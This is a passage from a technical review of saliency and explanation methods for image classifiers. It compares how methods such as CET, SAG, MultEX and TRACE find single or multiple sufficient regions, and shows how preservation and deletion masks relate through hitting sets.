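2. It computes the responsibility of each rectangle and divides those with a responsibility above zero into four again. It stops when the four parts have equal responsibility or when a part is less than a tenth of the image in height or width.
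3. It repeats the process from 50 random starting divisions, spreads each part's responsibility evenly over its pixels and averages the results.
4. It adds pixels in order of responsibility, hiding all the others, until the classifier returns the original label.

No step favors connected regions, but the last one limits what the explanation covers because it stops as soon as the label returns. Chockler and colleagues define an explanation as a minimal sufficient set and note that an image can have several, so the ranking may include both dogs while the finished explanation leaves out much of one. They also concede that the search could in theory miss important pixels surrounded by unimportant ones, although they did not encounter this in their experiments.

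CET's developers tested it on the Photo Bombing images, which they made by adding obstructions to ImageNet photographs. Because they knew which pixels they had covered, they could check whether an explanation included any of the obstruction. More than 60 per cent of CET's explanations avoided it entirely, which they describe as almost 20 per cent better than the runner-up, RISE, a method that scores pixels by hiding random parts of the image. CET's explanations were also consistently smaller than those of the other tools, including extremal perturbations. On another set of images, which showed partly hidden objects, a classifier designed for occlusion needed only the 20 per cent of pixels that CET ranked highest to classify the object correctly 80 per cent of the time.

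CET's advantage disappeared on ordinary photographs. In the Roaming Panda images, where a red panda is the known explanation for the label, CET located the panda 72.3 per cent of the time, against 70.7 per cent for extremal perturbations and 76.7 per cent for DeepCover, an earlier tool. This fits the idea that being able to use separate regions matters mainly when the object is in pieces.

The Photo Bombing result is good evidence that CET avoids irrelevant obstructions. It is only indirect evidence that classifiers rely on separate pieces, because an explanation entirely on one side of the obstruction also avoids it, and a small one does so more easily. Chockler and colleagues measured overlap and size, but counting the regions would have tested their argument more directly.

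### Evidence that any classifier could use

If the classifier ignores the right-hand dog, a mask that explains this classifier should leave that dog out, but the mask will be incomplete for someone who wants to find all the dogs. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018) pursue the second goal in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, where they look for all the evidence that any classifier could use.

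They illustrate the difference with an imaginary dataset in which every image consists of two identical halves. One classifier may look only at the left half and another only at the right, and both will be equally accurate. A mask for either classifier marks half of the evidence. Żołna and colleagues therefore choose a mask-producing network $m$ that does well on average over possible classifiers:

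$$m = \arg\max_{m'}\;\mathbb{E}_f\big[S(m',f)\big],$$

where the average gives more weight to classifiers that remain accurate on the images after masking. The score $S$ is high when the rest of the image leaves the classifier uncertain between classes and the mask is small. It has an L1 penalty but no total variation penalty.

This average cannot be computed exactly, but training a mask network and a classifier in turn approximates it. The classifier learns to recognise images from whatever the mask network leaves visible, and the mask network must then hide that evidence too. If the mask hides only the left dog, the classifier can learn to use the right one, so the mask has to grow to cover both. The mask network also trains against earlier versions of the classifier.

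Żołna and colleagues tested the masks by drawing a box around each one and comparing it with the object's true position. The box was wrong for 36.1 per cent of ImageNet validation images, against 53.5 per cent when they trained the same mask network against a fixed classifier. Keeping only the latest version of the classifier gave 36.5 per cent, so nearly all of the gain came from letting the classifier adapt rather than from keeping a varied collection. They kept only the largest connected component of each mask before drawing the box, so the result shows that the masks locate the dominant object well, but not whether they find a second one.

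A further test looked for leftover evidence by filling in the removed areas from the surrounding pixels and giving the images to a range of classifiers. Filling them in raised accuracy dramatically for masks trained against a fixed classifier, which suggests that those masks had fooled the classifier while leaving much of the object in place. It did not raise accuracy for the new masks.

These masks are a strong argument for completeness, but they no longer explain one classifier's decision. A doctor looking for every sign of disease in a scan may well prefer them, and Żołna and colleagues mention medical imaging as an application. They are a poor choice for an auditor who wants to know why a particular classifier made a mistake, because the mask can include evidence that the classifier never used and hide that it relied on only part of the relevant evidence. The mask network is also not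 given a class, so it may mark both animals in a photograph of a dog and a cat.

### Choosing segments

Several recent methods return to explaining a particular model. They divide the image into segments, often superpixels, and choose a set of them instead of adjusting pixel values. The chosen segments can lie anywhere, so they may form one region or many. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) applies this approach to multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in text. It chooses a limited number of superpixels that best account for the words the model generates.

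The simplest search is greedy: at each step, add the segment that improves the objective $F$ most. The theory behind it concerns submodular functions, for which a segment $\alpha$ adds less as the set grows:

$$F(A\cup\{\alpha\})-F(A)\;\ge\;F(B\cup\{\alpha\})-F(B)\quad\text{whenever } A\subseteq B,\ \alpha\notin B.$$

An image with two redundant dogs fits this pattern, because the second dog adds little to the score once the first is visible. Joint evidence does not fit, because if neither half of a dog raises the score alone but both together do, the second half adds more than the first.

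An earlier version of *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) treated the choice of segments as a submodular problem. The current version keeps the greedy search but drops that assumption, because neural networks can respond to combinations of segments. Its objective rewards segments that preserve the image's meaning for the model and segments whose removal destroys it. The removal term encourages covering both dogs. Another term rewards chosen segments for being different from each other, which counts against a second dog that resembles the first. That term has a weight of only 0.01, compared with 20 for preservation and 5 for removal, so it should rarely determine which segments are chosen. Chen and colleagues tested the method on CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, and on seven other large models. They report average improvements of 36.3 per cent on insertion, which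 measures how quickly the score rises as the top-ranked segments are added, and 39.6 per cent on deletion, which measures how quickly it falls as they are removed.

A greedy search can still miss joint evidence, such as the two halves of a dog, because neither half raises the score much on its own. In *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this with TRACE, which searches for whole sets of exactly $k$ segments out of 64, so both halves can enter together. TRACE samples many sets at random, scores each by showing the model only those segments, and keeps the best. It then samples again, with a higher chance of drawing segments that often appear in the best sets.

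Starting the greedy search from TRACE's set raised the insertion score for one version of CLIP from 0.8431 to 0.8679 on correctly classified images. On the classifier ResNet-101, the gain was smaller, from 0.8407 to 0.8478, and the deletion score, where lower is better, worsened from 0.1301 to 0.1420. The deletion score probably worsened because TRACE by default scores a set only by whether it is sufficient for the prediction, which doesn't reward including redundant evidence. When the set is removed, the evidence left outside it keeps the model's score for the class high.

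Gu and colleagues also used TRACE to correct wrong answers by vision-language models on RePOPE, a hallucination benchmark. Showing the models only the segments chosen for a single mask per image corrected 255 of 270 answers by Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 by LLaVA-v1.5-7B. However, the search looks for segments that make the correct answer more probable, so the result shows that such segments exist, not that the model relied on them when it saw the whole image.

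Users of TRACE have to choose $k$ in advance, much as users of Extremal Contours choose the number of contours. But $k$ limits only the amount of evidence. Nine segments can form anywhere from one to nine regions, so the search determines the number of regions, though that number also depends on how finely the image was divided.

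## The case for several separate explanations

A mask that covers both dogs on the lawn looks the same whether the label depends on having both dogs in view or only one. Anyone predicting the classifier's behaviour needs to know which is true, because if a person walks in front of the left-hand dog, the label changes only if it depends on both. Shitole and colleagues therefore want the explanation to be a list of minimal sufficient sets. The list has a separate entry for each dog if either is enough, and a single entry containing both if both are required.

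A list of this kind amounts to a logical formula. If $N_1, N_2, \dots$ are the minimal sufficient sets and $p$ stands for "patch $p$ is visible", the classifier gives the label with high confidence when

$$\bigvee_i \;\bigwedge_{p\in N_i} p$$

is true, that is, when every patch of $N_1$ is visible, or every patch of $N_2$, and so on. A single mask lists the patches but leaves out every "and" and "or". The formula is exact only if revealing more of the image never hurts the score. Shitole and colleagues call this assumption reasonable, though the porcupine that scored higher with most of its photograph hidden shows that it can fail.

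*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective from the same group at Oregon State University, traces the idea to a puzzling result with some photographs, including one of a school bus. A small patch was enough for the network to classify the image confidently, but removing that patch left the confidence high. The group concluded that the network must have had another way to recognise the bus.

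### Hiding one set and searching again

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, had already produced such lists for text, DNA sequences and handwritten digits. For a score $f$ and a threshold $\tau$, they look for "sufficient input subsets" $S_1,\dots,S_K$ that share no features and meet three conditions:

- Each set is enough by itself: $f(x_{S_k})\ge\tau$.
- No smaller part of any set is enough.
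- Whatever lies outside all the sets is not enough: $f(x_R)<\tau$, where $R$ is the remainder.

Hiding the whole list always changes the decision because of the condition on the remainder. The list therefore passes a deletion test that a single minimal sufficient set can fail.

Trying every combination of features would take far too long, so Carter and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Hide the features one by one, each time choosing the feature whose loss lowers the score least, until none are left. A hidden feature takes its average value in the data.
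2. Bring the features back in reverse order until the score reaches $\tau$. These features are the first set.
3. Hide that set permanently and repeat the procedure on the rest, stopping when the rest can no longer reach $\tau$.

In the image of two dogs on a lawn, the procedure hides the grass first because hiding it doesn't lower the score. If either dog is enough for the label, the procedure then hides one dog and finally the other. Restoring the dog it hid last reaches the threshold, so that dog forms the first set, and the second round finds the other dog. If both dogs are necessary for the label, the procedure has to restore both, and they end up in one set. Working backwards avoids the weakness of a greedy search that starts with everything hidden, because a feature's partners are still visible when the procedure tests it.

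Carter and colleagues prove that the procedure gets both cases right for certain idealised classifiers. If the score is the maximum of several detectors' outputs, and each detector uses its own part of the input and reaches the threshold, the procedure returns one set per detector. If the score is the minimum, it returns a single set that combines all the parts.

The main drawback is that the number of classifier runs grows with the square of the number of features. A digit of 28 by 28 pixels takes about 300,000 runs for the first set, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would take more than a billion. Methods for photographs therefore work with larger patches or rank the pixels first.

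Carter and colleagues forbid shared features to keep the search tractable and the list short, but this can make the procedure miss alternatives. Suppose the minimal sufficient sets of an image are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, D}. If the procedure finds {A, B} first, it masks A and B, so it cannot find either of the other sets. The list has one entry and meets all three conditions, although {A, C} and {B, D} would have made a list of two.

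### Structured attention graphs

Even a grid of 7 by 7 patches allows $2^{49}$ combinations, so Shitole and colleagues use a beam search, which follows only a fixed number of them at once. Their widest search starts from the 15 patches that an ordinary saliency map ranks highest. At each step, it extends each combination by one patch in 15 different ways, runs the classifier on all the results and keeps the best 15. A combination counts as an explanation if it is minimal and meets their 90 per cent threshold.

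They found that 80 per cent of ImageNet images have an explanation of at most 10 patches, about a fifth of the image. The retrospective adds that about 30 per cent have more than one explanation if two explanations may share a patch. It gives the sample as 5,000 images, but the original paper says the analysis used the whole validation set of 50,000.

The original paper also contradicts itself on how common multiple explanations are. In one table, the widest search finds an average of 1.87 non-overlapping explanations per image, and two is the most common number. In another, 79 per cent of images have exactly one and only 18 per cent have between two and five. The second table is more credible. When one shared patch is allowed, it lists 31 per cent of images as having two to five explanations, which agrees with the retrospective's figure. Its figure without overlap is also close to the result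 of an outside test, described below, which found more than one non-overlapping explanation for 17 per cent of images. The paper's summary of "2 explanations per image" without overlap and 5 with it is therefore probably too high. All these figures are for VGGNet, a network from 2014. They also count explanations rather than regions, and one explanation can consist of patches from opposite corners of the image.

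Shitole and colleagues present the results as a structured attention graph (SAG). The graph has three explanations at the top, chosen to share as few patches as possible. Each one branches into versions with one patch removed, then two, and so on, each labelled with the classifier's confidence. A branch ends when the confidence falls below 40 per cent.

The graph can therefore show regions that act as evidence together as well as regions that are alternatives. In one example, VGGNet labels a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart", apparently because a fence on the beach looks like one. The fence and its reflection together give a confidence of more than 83 per cent, the fence alone gives 52 per cent, and the reflection alone is not enough. A map that highlighted both would not show how much more the fence contributes than its reflection.

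### Testing the graphs on people

Shitole and colleagues tested whether the graphs help people predict a classifier's behaviour, using 60 engineering students divided into three groups. For each of ten photographs, students compared two copies with different parts hidden and guessed which copy the classifier would more confidently give the original label, first without an explanation and then with one. One group saw a SAG, another saw a map from Grad-CAM, which derives a coarse heatmap from the network's internal activity, and the third saw a map from I-GOS, which optimises a single mask.

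With a SAG, the students got 8.6 of the 10 questions right on average, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS and 5.3 for Grad-CAM ($p<0.0001$ for both differences). Guessing would give 5, so the two heatmaps barely helped. Students who used a SAG were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those who used heatmaps were about equally confident either way.

The result is impressive, but the test favored the graphs. According to the retrospective, it used photographs with multiple explanations, where a single heatmap is most likely to mislead. The questions were also about hiding patches, and a SAG shows the classifier's confidence with various patches hidden, so a student could often find a combination similar to the one in the question and read off the answer.

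A follow-up with 40 more students comes closer to testing the list of explanations on its own. One group saw only the three explanations at the top of each graph, without the reduced versions below, and did significantly worse than students with the full graph. Another group saw the full graph but could not click on an answer to highlight the matching patches. They also did worse than students who could click, but significantly better than students with heatmaps. Shitole and colleagues report no comparison with heatmaps for the group that saw only the three explanations. The study therefore supports showing people how the confidence changes as patches are removed, but it is unclear how much a plain list of explanations would help.

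Reading a structured attention graph (SAG) also takes effort. Students spent about 70 per cent longer on questions with a SAG than on questions with a heatmap. With an earlier version of the display, they spent 140 per cent longer than with no explanation and their answers did not improve, because they spent much of the time matching patches by eye.

### MultEX

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, object to the fixed grid, which can miss explanations that do not fit its squares. Their tool, MultEX, starts from a ranking of pixels by responsibility, as CET does, but extracts several explanations from it:

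1. It reveals a circle of the image at a random position, the "searchlight", and hides everything else.
2. If the classifier does not return the original label, MultEX enlarges the circle a few times. If that fails, it returns the circle to its original size and moves it towards pixels with higher average responsibility.
3. Once the label returns, it discards surplus pixels by applying CET's last step to the pixels inside the circle.
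4. After repeating this from many starting positions, it keeps the largest group of explanations in which no two overlap by more than a chosen limit. If several groups are equally large, it prefers the one that covers the smallest area.

It measures overlap with the Dice coefficient,

$$D(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|},$$

which is 0 for two sets with no common pixels and 1 for identical sets. Because MultEX collects candidates before it chooses among them, it can avoid the trap in which finding {A, B} first rules out {A, C} and {B, D}.

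Searching with a circle favours compact explanations, however, and Chockler and colleagues concede that explanations in several pieces can be hard for MultEX to find. They give one successful example, a bus with a man standing in front of it. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same photograph with ReX, the tool whose ranking MultEX uses. It reports that the rear tyre is enough for the label "bus", while the front tyre seems to need a small piece of the rear one. One photograph can thus have an explanation with one region and another with two. If that piece of the rear tyre also belongs to the first explanation, a ban on overlap would remove one of these explanations from the list.

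### How many explanations an image can have

No minimal sufficient set can contain another, since the larger one would then not be minimal. Sperner's theorem, a result in combinatorics, says how many sets can exist under this restriction. For an image of $n$ pixels or patches, the maximum is

$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}.$$

Chockler and colleagues show that a classifier can reach this limit. Suppose it labels an image "green" if at least half of the pixels are green, and the image is green all over. Any half of the pixels is a minimal sufficient set. Dividing the image into four patches would give six explanations, and using the 49 patches of Shitole and colleagues' grid would give about 63 trillion. Nobody could read the complete list, so every method has to select some of the explanations.

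Chockler and colleagues also prove that finding another explanation is no easier than finding the first. Checking that a set of pixels is sufficient takes one run of the classifier, but checking that it is minimal may require ruling out every smaller subset. Deciding whether a candidate is an explanation is therefore intractable in general (DP-complete), and it remains so when one explanation is already known. In their proof, the known explanation is the whole image and the task is to find a different one. Knowing that the whole image is an explanation doesn't help locate a smaller one, so the search is as hard as before.

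This is a worst-case result, and the proof has to treat the whole image as an explanation, although the whole image is rarely a minimal one. A minimal first explanation might still make a second easier to find, and in practice the same responsibility ranking is used to find all of them.

Choosing explanations with limited overlap is also hard, even when all the candidates are known. This matters little when there are few candidates, because a computer can check every possible group. Ten candidates, for example, form only 1,023 groups.

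### Comparing the two tools

Chockler and colleagues compared MultEX with SAG on three networks and three sets of photographs. Both tools could return up to ten non-overlapping explanations per image, but they define "sufficient" differently. For MultEX, a part is sufficient if the classifier ranks the original label first, however low its probability. Chockler and colleagues ran MultEX with this rule alone and again with SAG's requirement of 90 per cent of the original probability added. Their counts for about 3,900 ImageNet photographs give these percentages of images with more than one explanation.

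| Network | MultEX, label ranked first | MultEX, label ranked first and 90 per cent | SAG, 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92 | 48 | 30 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 98 | 13 | 28 |
| ViT-B/32 | 31 | 5 | 10 |

How often an image has several explanations depends far more on the choice of rule than on the choice of tool. On ConvNeXt-Large, a convolutional network from 2022, nearly every image has several explanations under the looser rule, compared with about one in eight under the stricter one. Chockler and colleagues infer that this network needs few pixels to assign a label but many to assign it with high confidence.

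The MultEX paper also claims that MultEX finds more explanations than SAG. Under the 90 per cent requirement, this is true only for ResNet-50. On ConvNeXt-Large, SAG finds several explanations for more images in all three sets of photographs. SAG does not require the original label to come first, but this can hardly account for the gap, because 99 per cent of the SAG explanations checked on ConvNeXt-Large met that condition. MultEX's circular searchlight may be part of the reason. A high probability may require pieces from distant parts of the image, which SAG's beam search can combine more easily. MultEX produces smaller explanations, averaging about 8 per cent of the image compared with 14 per cent for SAG.

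Chockler and colleagues also ran SAG on VGG19, a version of the network that Shitole and colleagues studied. In this outside test, they found more than one non-overlapping explanation for 17 per cent of images at a threshold of 90 per cent. The figure rose to 37 per cent at a threshold of 40 per cent, and to 61 per cent at a threshold of 10 per cent.

### The tennis player's shorts

The best example in favour of MultEX is a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet-50 labels "racket". MultEX found three explanations. Two contain part of the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23, and the third is a piece of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. A tool that stopped after one explanation could have returned a piece of the racket, giving no reason to suspect a problem.

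But a confidence of 0.25 is weak support. An ImageNet classifier always ranks one of its 1,000 classes first, even for a scrap of white cloth on a blank background. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses ReX to find sufficient sets, reports that the model's confidence in them is sometimes very low. If ResNet-50 gives the whole tennis photograph a confidence above 0.28, the shorts fail the 90 per cent test.

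The two pieces of racket would also fail that test, so comparing them with the shorts is still informative. When the rest of the photograph is hidden, ResNet-50 classifies a piece of the shorts as a racket at least as readily as a piece of the racket itself. This is useful when looking for errors, but it does not show that the shorts contributed much to the label of the full photograph. Blurring the shorts in the original and measuring how far the probability of that label falls could test this.

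Chockler and colleagues object that, under SAG's threshold, a part of the image can reach 90 per cent of the original probability without having the original label. If the whole photograph scores 0.30 for "racket", a part that scores 0.27 qualifies even if it scores 0.40 for another class. This flaw is real but usually small. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, the original label ranked first in 94 per cent of the SAG explanations they checked. The figure fell to 2 per cent when they lowered the threshold to 0.01. That result is a good reason to keep the threshold high or add a condition on the label, but it is little evidence against the 90 per cent that Shitole and colleagues recommend.

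They also object that SAG's definition can admit thousands of explanations for one image, which they find implausible for a photograph of a dog. The threshold is not the main cause. If a label needs any 10 of 20 patches, there are 184,756 minimal sufficient sets, whether "sufficient" refers to the label or to the probability. Their own green image reaches the theoretical maximum under their own rule. Most of these sets are near-duplicates, which both tools remove by limiting overlap. Lowering the required confidence generally makes the list longer, as the table and the VGG19 results show.

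The most defensible test of sufficiency requires both the original label and a high share of the original probability, which MultEX offers as an option. However, this test may exclude surprising explanations with weak support, such as the shorts. Kelly and Chockler suggest keeping them visible by separating the pixels that are sufficient for the label from the "adjustment pixels", which are needed to bring the confidence up to that of the whole image. A reader could then see both the shorts and how much more of the photograph ResNet-50 needs to reach its original confidence.

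### Optimised masks that avoid one another

SAG and MultEX search among combinations of patches or pixels, but gradient descent can produce separate explanations too. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (Byra and Skibbe, 2025) adapts the fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues for this purpose. It stores the mask in a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and a target area and returns the mask value at that pixel. One network thus provides masks of every size, and these change more smoothly as the area grows than separately optimised masks do.

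To get a second explanation, they train a new network from scratch with a penalty for overlapping with the first mask:

$$\mathcal{L}(M)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}(M)+\lambda_d\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dice}}(M,M^b).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}$ rewards a high class probability and keeps the mask's area at its target, and $M^b$ combines all the masks found so far. The last term is based on the Dice coefficient and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. The method blurs everything outside the new mask, including the earlier explanations, so the new mask must contain its own evidence for the class.

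In a photograph of a boat, the successive masks marked different parts of the boat, as well as the water and the sky. The fifth mask marked the sky and water together. Byra and Skibbe suggest that the network may compare the two, which would make them joint evidence. They did not test this, which they could have done by, for instance, showing the classifier the sky and the water separately.

They also applied the method to ResNet-50 on 752 ImageNet photographs with detailed object outlines. On average, 68 per cent of the first mask lay on the object, compared with 42 per cent of the second and 30 per cent of the third. They take this as a sign that later explanations lie more often at the edge of the object or outside it. The decline could mean that ResNet-50 recognises many objects by their surroundings, as the boat suggests, or that the later masks are poor explanations. The penalty pushes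 each new mask away from the evidence already found, whether or not any other evidence remains. Byra and Skibbe do not report how often the second and third masks reach the target probability, so we cannot tell how many of them are sufficient.

Their results also show that a single optimised mask can be arbitrary. For some photographs, retraining the network from different random starting values gave a mask that did not overlap with the first, although both looked plausible.

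*EXP-CAM* (2025) describes a method that looks for very small masks that preserve the label. For one otter, it needed only about 2 per cent of the pixels, mostly on the face and fur. For a photograph of several otters, a case closer to the two dogs, it produced a separate explanation for each animal. This single example does not show how reliably the method separates animals.

### Choosing which explanations to show

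The full list of explanations can be enormous, so readers see only a selection. Shitole and colleagues show three that differ from one another, because they worry that more would overwhelm people. MultEX is designed to show as many as the overlap limit allows. Both rules favour variety, which is useful for finding errors but can make an unusual explanation as prominent as a typical one.

Other rules for choosing which explanations to show would give different results. In the tennis photograph, showing only the most confident explanation would leave the reader with the shorts and no racket, and choosing the explanations that look most sensible would hide the shorts. For the bus, the smallest explanation that MultEX found is a thin strip along the left side, but Chockler and colleagues suspect that a person would prefer the larger one in two pieces. People's preferences are a poor guide, though,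 if an explanation is supposed to reveal how the classifier works. According to the Oregon State retrospective, heatmaps in many of the group's studies increased people's trust in a network without helping them predict its behavior, and sometimes made their predictions worse.

Another possibility is to choose explanations that recur across many images. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* first translates each minimal sufficient set into the names of the parts it covers, such as "head, wing and beak". It then picks the combination of parts that explains the most images of a class, and repeats this with the remaining images until all are explained. The result is a short list of rules, joined by "or", for a class such as bee-eaters.

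This makes it easier to distinguish a general pattern in the classifier's behaviour from a quirk of one photograph. If shorts turned up as a sufficient set in hundreds of pictures labelled "racket", that would be much stronger evidence of a real error than a single example at 0.25. But the method needs only one rule to cover each photograph, so it can leave out a common alternative that always appears alongside a more common one. If the classifier can recognise every bee-eater by its head and most by their wings as well, the list may contain only the head.

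## How the question put to the classifier sets the number of regions

If a classifier can recognise a bee-eater by either its head or its wings alone, keeping one of them visible preserves the label, but removing the label requires hiding both. For the same classifier and photograph, a preservation mask therefore needs one region and a deletion mask needs two. This difference does not depend on a smoothness penalty, as a small calculation without one can show.

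The scores in this calculation are invented. There are two regions, each either fully visible or fully hidden, and each region a mask selects adds a penalty of 0.1. In the preservation game, the mask selects regions to keep, and the best mask maximizes the score minus the total penalty. In the deletion game, it selects regions to hide, and the best mask minimizes the remaining score plus the total penalty.

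### Two dogs, either of which is enough

Suppose the classifier can recognise either dog on the lawn without the other, so the dogs are redundant evidence. The best result in each game is in bold.

| Visible | Score for "dog" | Preservation (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither dog | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.22** |
| Dog A | 0.90 | **0.80** | 1.00 |
| Dog B | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
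| Both dogs | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

Preservation keeps only dog A, because adding dog B raises the score by 0.05 but adds a penalty of 0.1. Deletion hides both dogs. Any penalty between 0.05 and 0.465 per region gives the same two results.

But the deletion mask may be hard to find. Hiding only dog A raises the objective from 0.95 to 0.98, and hiding only dog B raises it to 1.00. A search that starts from the full image, hides one region at a time and accepts only improvements will therefore stay at the full image. Gradient descent can fade both dogs at once, but this may not help. If we interpolate between the four scores in the table, fading both dogs together raises the objective slightly at first and brings it below 0.95 only once they have faded by about 10 per cent. Gradient descent from the full image would therefore return to it. Fong and Vedaldi instead start from a central circle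 that suppresses the score by 99 per cent. With dogs at opposite ends of the lawn, the circle would have to hide enough of both to do this, so their search would begin past the initial rise in the objective.

Dabkowski and Gal give a real example with a photograph of seals. The smallest sufficient region they found shows part of one seal's face, including its whiskers, and the classifier is over 90 per cent confident that it shows a seal. The smallest destroying region is much larger, and deleting it removes nearly all the evidence of seals. They do not count regions, and their masks had a smoothness penalty, but the two regions differ as the invented scores predict.

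### One dog behind a post

If a post hides the middle of a single dog and the classifier needs both visible parts to recognise it, those parts are joint evidence.

| Visible | Score for "dog" | Preservation (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Head | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Hindquarters | 0.08 | −0.02 | **0.18** |
| Both parts | 0.90 | **0.70** | 0.90 |

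Preservation now needs two regions, while deletion only has to hide the head. Preservation is also now the game in which a step-by-step search has difficulty. If the search starts from a fully hidden image, revealing the head lowers the objective from 0.02 to 0, so the search stops. Fong and colleagues avoid this by starting with everything visible.

Running both games can therefore show whether the evidence is redundant, in which case preservation keeps one region and deletion hides two, or joint, in which case preservation keeps two and deletion hides one. The hybrid objective, which rewards a high score for the kept part and a low score for the rest, doesn't distinguish these cases because it selects both regions in each. Selecting both dogs has a value of 0.95 − 0.02 − 0.2 = 0.73, selecting both parts of the split dog has a value of 0.68, and every other choice has a negative value. The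 hybrid objective suits someone who only wants a mask of all the evidence.

A deletion mask does not answer the preservation question, though it is easily mistaken for an answer. The head of the split dog is the best deletion mask, but it scores only 0.10 by itself. Fong and Vedaldi describe a Pekinese's face, the upper half of a truck and the spoon beside the chocolate sauce as "minimally sufficient parts", although they found them by deletion.

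The difference between the deletion and preservation games also complicates a comparison by Fong and colleagues. Their extremal masks picked out several animals, while the 2017 masks formed one connected component, and they suspected the smoothness penalty was the cause. But if they ran each method in its usual form, the 2017 masks came from deletion and the extremal masks from preservation. When several animals are joint evidence, deletion has to hide only one of them and preservation has to keep them all, so the masks would differ even without a smoothness penalty. When the animals are redundant evidence, deletion should have hidden all of them, so a smoothness penalty or a search stuck in a local optimum would be a more likely reason for the single region.

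### The score and the target

The number of regions in a preservation mask also depends on how high the score has to stay. The sweep over areas showed that a mask may need to include both dogs to keep the full raw score, which Fong and colleagues used as their target, even when one dog is enough to keep 90 per cent of the probability.

Suppose the raw score for "dog" is 8 with only dog A visible, 7 with only dog B and 12 with both, and all the other classes combined count as much as one class with a raw score of 3. Neither dog reaches 12 by itself. But the probability of "dog" is 0.993 with dog A, 0.982 with dog B and 0.9999 with both, so either dog passes the 90 per cent target by itself.

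The result changes because of the switch to softmax, not because of the 10 per cent discount. Ninety per cent of the raw score is 10.8, which still requires both dogs. Fong and colleagues' general definition allows any fraction of the raw score as the target, and dog A alone is enough if that fraction is two thirds or less. But a fraction of a raw score has no fixed meaning, because adding 100 to the raw score of every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged while dog A alone now reaches 108 out of 112, or 96 per cent. Requiring the full score avoids this problem, since 108 is still less than 112.

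Whether evidence is redundant or joint therefore depends on the target score. In the first table, dog A scores 0.90, dog B scores 0.88 and both together score 0.95. At a target of 0.85, each dog is a minimal sufficient set. At 0.89, only dog A is, and dog B does not appear in any minimal sufficient set. At 0.93, neither dog is enough alone, so the pair is joint evidence.

The choice of target can change a mask greatly. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that ResNet-50 labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels is enough to produce the same label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. Matching the original confidence takes 82 per cent of the image.

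### How the two games are related

The two games are connected, even though they give different answers. A set of regions is a minimal destroying set if hiding all of it loses the classification but hiding only part of it does not. The two dogs have two minimal sufficient sets, {A} and {B}, and one minimal destroying set, {A, B}. The split dog has one minimal sufficient set, {head, hindquarters}, and two minimal destroying sets, {head} and {hindquarters}. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) has an abstract example with the same structure as the split dog.

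The general rule uses the idea of a hitting set, which is a set that shares at least one member with every set in a given collection. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the collection of all minimal sufficient sets, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of all minimal destroying sets, and MHS gives all the minimal hitting sets of a collection, then

$$\mathcal{D}=\mathrm{MHS}(\mathcal{S}) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{S}=\mathrm{MHS}(\mathcal{D}).$$

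In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved this for explanations of machine learning models, building on Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosis. They call the minimal sufficient sets abductive explanations and the minimal destroying sets contrastive explanations.

This explanation assumes that revealing more of an image never loses the classification. Hiding a set $D$ then loses the classification exactly when $D$ includes at least one region from every minimal sufficient set, so that none of those sets remains fully visible. Conversely, a set $S$ is sufficient exactly when hiding everything else preserves the classification. This means that no minimal destroying set lies entirely outside $S$, so $S$ includes at least one region from each of them.

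The rule does not always turn one region into two or two into one. The minimal sufficient sets {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, D}, which caused trouble for Carter and colleagues' procedure, have the minimal hitting sets {A, B}, {A, D} and {B, C}. If the four patches do not touch, each game gives a mask with two regions, but the masks can differ.

The rule also implies that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal destroying set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. The complete lists from the two games therefore cover the same regions and differ only in how they group them. A single mask from either game shows only one entry from its list, so it can miss some of these regions. A mask of every region on the list would be the same for both games, which gives "every relevant region" a precise meaning once we fix the classification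 and the target.

According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), finding the minimal destroying sets and then computing a smallest hitting set is often faster than searching directly for a smallest sufficient set. Computing a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but modern solvers can often do it in practice.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete explanations

Ignatiev and colleagues can prove their theorem for any classifier because they count a set of features as sufficient only if the label stays the same whatever values the remaining features take. This definition makes sense for a table with a few columns, but it is too strict for a photograph, where a small dog is unlikely to guarantee the label "dog" if a large cat can fill the rest of the image.

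Kelly and Chockler replace the hidden pixels with a fixed masking value instead, and distinguish three kinds of explanation:

- A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that gives the original label with everything else masked.
- A necessary explanation is a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the label when everything else stays visible.
- A complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary in this sense, and no smaller part of it is both.

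If "dog" ranks first exactly when its score is high, the first of these explanations has one region for the two dogs and two for the split dog. The second has two for the two dogs and one for the split dog, and the third has two in both cases. Completeness, like the hybrid objective, gives two regions in both cases.

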